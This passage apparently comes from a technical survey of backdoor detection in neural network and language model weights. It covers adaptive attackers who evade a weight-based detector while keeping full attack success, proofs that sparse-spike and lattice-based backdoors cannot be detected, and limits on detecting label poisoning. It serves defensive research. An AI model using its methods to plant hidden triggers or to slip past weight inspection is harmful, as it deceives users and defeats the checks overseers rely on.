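A total-norm test on the difference also requires an estimate of how large a clean change should be. Khilar found that the norms of clean fine-tunes, relative to their median, ranged from 0.960 to 1.047 on one base model, from 0.852 to 1.199 on a second and from 0.595 to 1.274 on a third. Even in the narrowest range, the squared norm can be almost 10% above its median. A direction below the threshold adds less than one part in 4,096, so nearly 400 such directions could fit within that margin. The reference model helps mainly by lowering the threshold for individual directions, and much less by making a total-norm test precise.

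### Tests with informed attackers

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone publishes it. But many papers on weight-based detection test only attackers who don't know the detector. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, for example, leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

When Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the detector, trigger recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, and found that no method resisted every evasion they tried.

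Two triggers are too few to estimate how often an informed attacker would succeed. A method that recovered three quarters of such triggers would miss two in a row about 6% of the time. But the result shows that evasion is possible without weakening the backdoor, so the 14 recoveries out of 14 on ordinary backdoors are not evidence of how the method performs against someone trying to evade it.

The ease of evasion is less surprising given the earlier finding that resetting every weight behind Khilar's statistic left the attack almost intact. If the backdoor doesn't depend on the trace that a detector measures, an attacker can suppress the trace and keep the backdoor. A detector that measured the backdoor's mechanism would be harder to evade, because suppressing what it measures would damage the attack. This is a practical reason to test whether the backdoor depends on an outlier, as well as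 whether the outlier predicts a backdoor.

### How a defender can respond

A defender could report more than one candidate trigger. Khilar trained eight models to evade detection, four for each of the two triggers. In all eight, part of the trigger still ranked first at one of the places where the method reads the weights, though no longer first overall. Listing the top candidate from each place, about ten in total, would have included part of the trigger every time.

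The longer list gives a weaker result, and Khilar did not measure its false positive rate. If a clean model had an independent 1% chance of producing a suspicious candidate at each of ten places, 9.6% of clean models would produce at least one. The defender would have to follow up each candidate, and a new attacker could try to suppress the whole list. Khilar therefore doesn't present the longer list as a defence.

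An attacker has more to hide when the defender checks both a model's weights and its behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that weight-based methods and methods based on activations or outputs failed on different evasions, so they recommend using both. This helps only if an alarm from either method triggers an investigation, because if both alarms were required, the attacker would need to evade only one method. But the false positive rates can then add up, so two methods that each flag 1% of clean models could together flag up to 2%.

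The defender can then remove some of these false alarms by running the model. They add each candidate trigger identified from the weights to ordinary prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's. This also rules out phrases that the model merely learned to recognise. The test is also useful because the size of a spike may not match the size of its effect. An attacker can make the planted term faint, but the payload still has to appear when the trigger does.

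Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the evasions separately, so it is not known whether one model could pass both kinds of test. The behavioural check fails if no candidate is close enough to the trigger to switch the payload on.

Khilar concludes more generally that a test's choice of which weights to examine should depend as little as possible on the suspect. The attacker chooses the learning rate and the length of training, and both affect how much the weights change. A rule that skips matrices with small changes therefore lets the attacker influence which matrices the defender examines.

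Such a rule can also weaken without any attacker. One of Khilar's cutoffs, 0.8 times the smallest change found among clean models, was 0.768 for one base model and 0.476 for another. That minimum can only fall or stay the same as the defender adds clean models, so the cutoff can loosen over time.

Fixing the set of matrices in advance avoids both problems. The attacker also can't control the trusted base model or the clean fine-tunes used for the null distribution, provided the defender obtained them independently. But any weight-based test must read the suspect's weights, and the attacker can set all of them. Khilar's final rule decides where to look using a fixed set of layers and almost nothing else about the suspect, and the informed attacker still defeated it.

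## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected from weights

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable rules out a whole class of detectors, including ones not yet invented, whereas a backdoor that evades one detector may still be caught by another. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. One of its constructions adds a rank-one term to a weight matrix, consistent with the low-rank hypothesis, but if a widely held assumption is true, no efficient test can detect that term.

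### Computational and statistical undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, which returns a clean classifier, with an attacker's procedure, which returns a backdoored classifier and a secret key. The key lets the attacker flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly. A detector receives a classifier and predicts which procedure produced it. Its advantage is the share of backdoored classifiers it flags minus the share of clean classifiers it flags. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored classifiers and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.55, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0.

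A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient detector has an advantage close to zero. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the advantage is close to zero even for detectors with unlimited computing time. This requires a small total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models. That distance is the largest possible difference between an event's probability under the two distributions, so no detector's advantage can exceed it.

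The guarantee also depends on what the detector can access. Goldwasser and colleagues first consider a detector that can run the model but can't read its weights. Their construction for this case works with any classifier. It treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A checking circuit runs alongside the classifier and changes its output when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. But the construction does not disguise the circuit, and Eggen and colleagues point out that a defender can easily find it by inspecting the weights.

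### Sparse spikes

One of the constructions uses a sparse spike to hide a backdoor from a detector that reads the weights. Unlike a dense spike, a sparse one can leave clear evidence in the matrix even below the detection threshold, but finding that evidence may take an impractical amount of computing.

Suppose the defender has t weight vectors of d numbers each, such as the incoming weights of t neurons in a layer with d inputs. In a clean layer, all the numbers are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. In a planted layer, each vector is

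g = h + √θ · z · v.

Here h is a clean vector, z is a Gaussian number drawn separately for each neuron, and v is a fixed unit vector with only k nonzero entries. The variance of the vectors is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Stacking the vectors as the rows of a matrix gives noise plus a rank-one term with input direction v. In the units of the earlier formulas, θ is the square of the spike's strength.

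*Optimal Detection of Sparse Principal Components in High Dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) derives how large θ must be for a test to tell the two cases apart. A test based on the largest singular value, or equivalently on the largest eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix, works only when θ exceeds about √(d/t), the detection threshold in these units.

Berthet and Rigollet's best test uses the sparsity. For every set of k coordinates, it calculates the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, and it keeps the highest value found. A k by k matrix contains much less noise than a d by d one, so a weaker spike stands out when the test reaches the right set. It works when θ is of order √(k log d / t), and Berthet and Rigollet prove that no test can improve on that order. But with d = 10,000 and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets to try.

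Known efficient tests need θ to be of order k√(log d / t). A rough argument explains why. If the nonzero entries of v are equal in size, the spike changes the covariance of each pair of its coordinates by θ/k. Sampling noise changes each estimated covariance by about 1/√t, and the largest of these random changes is of order √(log d / t). The spike therefore becomes visible in a single covariance when θ/k reaches √(log d / t). Berthet and Rigollet's efficient test is more sophisticated than a search for one large covariance, but it needs a spike of about the same size.

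The table gives the three scales for d = t = 10,000, without constant factors.

| Nonzero entries (k) | Any test | Efficient sparse tests | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 30 | 1 |

An exhaustive search can find a spike with 20 nonzero entries and a strength between 0.14 and 0.61, but no known efficient test can. There is no such hard range for a spike confined to one coordinate. With 100 nonzero entries, the hard range runs from 0.30 to 1, because the top eigenvalue is the better of the two efficient tests. The range almost disappears again when the spike has 1,000 nonzero entries.

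These numbers show how the tests compare as matrices grow, and they are not exact cutoffs. The explicit constants in Berthet and Rigollet's proof guarantee error rates below 1% for the exhaustive test at k = 20 only when θ exceeds about 0.71. The test probably works for θ well below 0.71, but the proof does not establish this.

A defender with more weight vectors can find weaker spikes. For a fixed θ of about 1, an exhaustive search needs on the order of k log d vectors, or about 180 in the example with k = 20. Efficient algorithms need on the order of k² log d, or about 3,700. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) still describes this as the conjectured minimum for efficient algorithms, and finds that standard combinatorial algorithms can fail with that many vectors if the rest of the covariance is not uniform. Trained weights have other structure, so a defender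 can't assume that algorithms designed for a spike in pure noise will work on them.

### The planted clique conjecture

Nobody has proved that efficient tests must fail in the hard range. The main evidence that they do comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph on n nodes, where a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether they are linked. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, and the largest clique in such a graph has roughly 2 log₂ n nodes. The problem is to tell whether someone has planted a clique by choosing k nodes at random and adding every missing link between them.

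An exhaustive search succeeds once k is somewhat larger than 2 log₂ n, which is about 27 for n = 10,000. Known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be of order √n, which is 100 in the same example. According to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when k grows more slowly than √n, for example in proportion to n^0.4.

A planted clique is a small hidden set of unusually strongly connected nodes, much as a sparse spike creates a small hidden set of unusually strongly correlated coordinates. Berthet and Rigollet used this similarity to build a reduction that turns a graph into data for the sparse-spike test. A much better efficient test would therefore also find planted cliques that, under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can find.

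The conjecture was still open in late 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives faster algorithms for cliques of order √n. One of them finds cliques of 0.34√n nodes in about the time it takes to multiply two n by n matrices. Slower polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques whose size is any smaller fixed fraction of √n. The conjecture concerns cliques whose size becomes a vanishing fraction of √n as the graph grows, so these results don't contradict it. Kunisky and Mao also list several broad families of algorithms that provably fail in this range, including low-degree polynomials and algorithms that use only statistical queries.

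Cryptographers are confident enough in the problem's difficulty to base encryption on it. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, constructed a public-key encryption scheme that is secure if a form of the conjecture and a second conjecture about noisy equations both hold. The planted clique conjecture is still unproven, though decades of attempts to refute it have failed. An efficient algorithm for smaller cliques would remove the basis for every undetectability result that depends on the conjecture.

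### The theorem for one-layer random networks

Goldwasser and colleagues use sparse spikes to plant a backdoor in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The honest procedure draws every neuron's incoming weights from a standard Gaussian distribution and never trains them. The network averages the neurons' outputs and compares the average with a threshold fitted to the data. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the weights from a distribution with a sparse spike along a secret direction s. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds λs to the input, where λ > 0.

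For an input of length 1, each neuron receives a weighted sum with a standard deviation of 1, and the average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Adding λs raises the variance of the sum to about 1 + λ²(1 + θ). With θ = 0.3 and λ = 4, the average output rises to 1.86. This is well above any threshold that would split ordinary inputs between the two labels, so the network labels the triggered input positive.

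If the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The theorem requires the number of neurons to be proportional to the number of inputs d, and the secret direction to have d^α nonzero entries, where α is below 1/2. With d = 10,000 inputs, the same number of neurons and 20 nonzero entries, θ = 0.3 is in the range where detection is hard. It is also well below 1, so the planted term does not create an outlying singular value.

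The paper's supporting lemma only requires θ to stay below some constant, which is not enough if the secret direction has far fewer than √d nonzero entries. In that case, the scale at which known efficient tests succeed, k√(log d / t), falls to zero as the network grows. A spike with fixed θ would eventually become easy to detect, so θ has to shrink too. The proof that the backdoor works requires λ to exceed 1/θ, so a weaker spike needs a longer trigger. With θ = 0.3, the trigger must be more than 3.3 times as long as the input.

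A second construction replaces the ReLU with a cosine and relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The attacker draws weights whose components along a secret direction cluster around evenly spaced values. The spacing is so fine that the variance along this direction hardly changes, so the singular values contain almost no evidence of the direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the network's answer. Here too, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers and can train the output layer by any standard method.

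Proof that a provider ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not reveal the backdoor, because the provider would have done both. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the provider generated them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this as a defense that doesn't require detection. It suits a client who only rents computing power, but is much harder to apply when the provider also designs the training.

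The ReLU guarantee is weaker than the usual standard in cryptography. Eggen and colleagues note that it limits a detector's advantage only to o(1), meaning that the advantage goes to zero as the network grows, but possibly very slowly. Cryptographers usually require it to shrink faster than one over any power of the size. The difference matters if the defender can combine evidence from many models. Suppose a detector flags 51% of backdoored models and 49% of clean ones, and a publisher has released 10,000 independently generated models that are either all backdoored or all clean. On average, the detector would flag 5,100 models if they were backdoored and 4,900 if they were clean, with a standard deviation of about 50. The defender could then tell the cases apart, even though the detector is nearly useless on a single model.

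### How much the hidden key is worth

A backdoor gives its owner an advantage only if other people can't do the same thing without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders can. The paper measures a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples its owner can make with the best that an efficient outsider can make. A strength above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The paper reports a strength below 1 for the cosine network, so an outsider without the key can do better than the owner.

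The ReLU network has a similar weakness. Its average output depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone can raise the output by adding a long enough vector in any direction. With θ = 0.3, the attacker's trigger of length 4 has the same effect as an unrelated vector of length 4.56, so the key lets the attacker use a vector only about 12% shorter. A clean network would respond to the longer vector in the same way. The theorem proves that the spike can stay hidden, but the spike adds little to what any user could already do.

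This network also differs from the ones people download because its first layer keeps its random starting weights, which developers would normally train. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can survive it, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

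### Statistical undetectability

Bogdanov and colleagues address both the strength of the backdoor and the dependence on a computational assumption. Their construction also uses a frozen first layer of Gaussian weights, but this layer must compress its input, so its m by n weight matrix A has far fewer rows than columns. The later layers can be deep and trained if they neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel intensities.

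The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws the rows of A from a Gaussian distribution, conditioned on each row's inner product with z being extremely close to zero. Adding z to any input x therefore changes every coordinate of x but hardly changes the output of the first layer. The later layers preserve this near-match, so the network gives x and x + z almost the same output.

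Suppose the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 outputs. Adding an ordinary vector of 1s and −1s shifts each output by about 100, while adding z shifts it by on the order of 10⁻²⁸ in exact arithmetic. Rounding the weights to 32-bit precision would increase the shift from z, but only to a few millionths.

The backdoor doesn't show up in the singular values. A 100 by 10,000 matrix maps 9,900 independent directions exactly to zero, so one more direction with almost no output isn't unusual. A clean Gaussian matrix also maps some vectors of 1s and −1s almost to zero, because there are 2^10,000 such vectors. The attacker's matrix has no special property that a clean one lacks, but the attacker knows one of these vectors, and finding one from the matrix alone is hard.

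A small statistical difference remains because some Gaussian matrices have more of these vectors than others, and the attacker's procedure is more likely to produce the matrices that have many. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They also describe an efficient detector that gets some advantage from the difference, so a tighter proof could not eliminate it. In the example, √(m/n) is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a first layer that compresses its input by a factor of 10,000. The guarantee is therefore strong only for layers that discard most of their input dimensions.

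The payload also differs from that of an ordinary backdoor. In the street-sign example, a small trigger causes a large change in the answer, whereas here the answer stays almost the same when a change to the input should have changed it. That could be harmful in a system that compares images, because the attacker could make two different images match. But the theorem does not provide a trigger that makes the model produce an answer the attacker chooses.

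### Which part depends on lattices

The proof that the two distributions of weights are close needs no cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that certain lattice problems are hard only to show that outsiders can't efficiently find pairs of inputs that match nearly as well as the attacker's. An efficient algorithm for those problems would not make the backdoored model easier to tell from a clean one, but it would let outsiders find matching pairs in both models, and the attacker's key would lose much of its value.

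In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of the other results strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

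The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues and the cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues both rely on the hardness of general lattice problems, which lack this extra structure. The new attack therefore does not appear to weaken either construction. It does not affect the ReLU network, which depends on planted cliques instead.

### Extensions to trained models

These proofs work for random layers because the distribution of clean weights is known exactly. A pretrained network is a single set of weights from a distribution nobody can write down. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-spike proof to pretrained image classifiers, but its clean reference is the pretrained model with random noise added to its weights, not the original model. Eggen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to trained image classifiers, but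 they only conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model.

Neither result protects the attacker from a defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights. The defender could subtract those weights from the suspect model's and see that someone had changed the model, but might not be able to tell whether the change contained a backdoor.

The closest results for language models are further from ordinary practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues that hides backdoors with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program without changing what it does. The method is far too slow to use, and the proof requires even models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs. Eggen and colleagues discuss a construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions into the weights of a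 transformer. No efficient method can trigger this backdoor without the key, but a detector that reads the weights may still be able to recognise it.

### No universal detector

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a single detector could work against every poisoning attack. In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀, and the attacker replaces a share of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained weights and some additional clean examples. Its error probability must be at most α for every clean distribution P₀ and every P_b whose total variation distance from P₀ is at least 1 − β.

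Their theorem covers an even better-informed detector, one that sees the full training set and knows P₀ exactly. A detector that sees only the trained weights can't do better. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector has a worst-case error probability of 1/2, the same as guessing. If the number of possible examples is a large but finite number K, an error probability of α requires at least about

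√(βK · log(1/(2α)))

training examples.

For intuition, suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any member of a huge set, while the attacker's examples come only from a secret tenth of that set. The two distributions are very different, with a total variation distance of 0.9, but the detector doesn't know which tenth the attacker chose. Until examples begin to repeat, a sample from a random tenth of the set looks the same as a sample from the whole set. The number of examples needed for repeats to become common grows like the square root of the size of the set, as in the theorem.

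For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, K is about 10^1888. With β = 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the bound is more than 10^943 training examples, far more than any realistic dataset contains.

Detection can still work on real attacks, because photographs and sentences don't come from arbitrary distributions and most attackers use triggers with some recognisable form. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors work in specific settings, but conclude that every successful detector must rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them. A test for outlying singular values relies on the attack leaving a strong, concentrated change in the weights. They also criticise how researchers test defences, because almost all the evaluations they examined used only backdoored models and therefore gave no false positive rate.

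### Backdoors installed through labels

The constructions that hide a backdoor from a detector with access to the weights require the attacker to control the random numbers or the weights themselves. Many attackers can only poison the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on what these attackers can hide. Kaneko uses "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. The verifier may simply check for a phrase, or it may recognise a writing style that fits an unlimited number of texts. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can install a verifier that nobody else can reconstruct.

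Kaneko's result covers attacks in which the verifier influences training only through the labels, which indicate whether each example should produce the payload. The training program, starting weights and random numbers must not otherwise depend on the verifier.

The proof is that if training on labelled examples produces a working backdoor, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. Checking whether the backdoor fires on an input therefore approximates the verifier well. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a similar approximation. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, and the two kinds are equally common, the approximation is wrong on 3% of inputs.

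If an efficient algorithm can learn the verifier, the attacker can install it with poisoned labels, but the defender can reconstruct it from the same number of examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, poisoned labels can't install it either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and the same proof applies if the key influences the weights only through labels.

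Kaneko also gives general bounds on the number of examples needed for reconstruction, which depend on the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible combination. Reconstructing any verifier in the class with an error rate of at most ε takes on the order of D/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is too loose to be useful for large language models. With D at one billion and ε at 1%, it would be on the order of 100 billion examples. The argument about repeating the attacker's training is much more informative, because an attacker may have needed only a few hundred examples.

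Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two verifiers that each depended on a secret key. The first verifier's key was a single secret position, and the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the verifier rose together. Finding the second verifier's key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, and both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance. Backdoors triggered by grammar, style or word statistics followed the same pattern as the first verifier.

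The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because its attacker can only poison labels and the attackers in those results have more control. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker chooses the random numbers. Kaneko also cites 2025 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which backdoors can be impossible to defend against if the attacker chooses the model's function directly.

### Why reconstruction is not detection

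Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, and so already knows that the model has a backdoor. Someone screening a downloaded model has no such examples, and reading the weights doesn't automatically provide them. Kaneko suggests they might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from an investigation after an attack. Reconstruction then lets the defender block new triggers of the same kind as well as the ones already seen.

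Detection can also succeed without reconstructing the trigger. For example, a classifier trained on the norms of weight changes might flag a poisoned adapter without providing any information about the trigger.

In the proof, the defender trains a new model on the labelled examples and uses it to recognise triggers, so the defender doesn't need to examine the suspect model's weights. The guarantee would therefore hold even if no test could distinguish the poisoned model's weights from those of a clean one.
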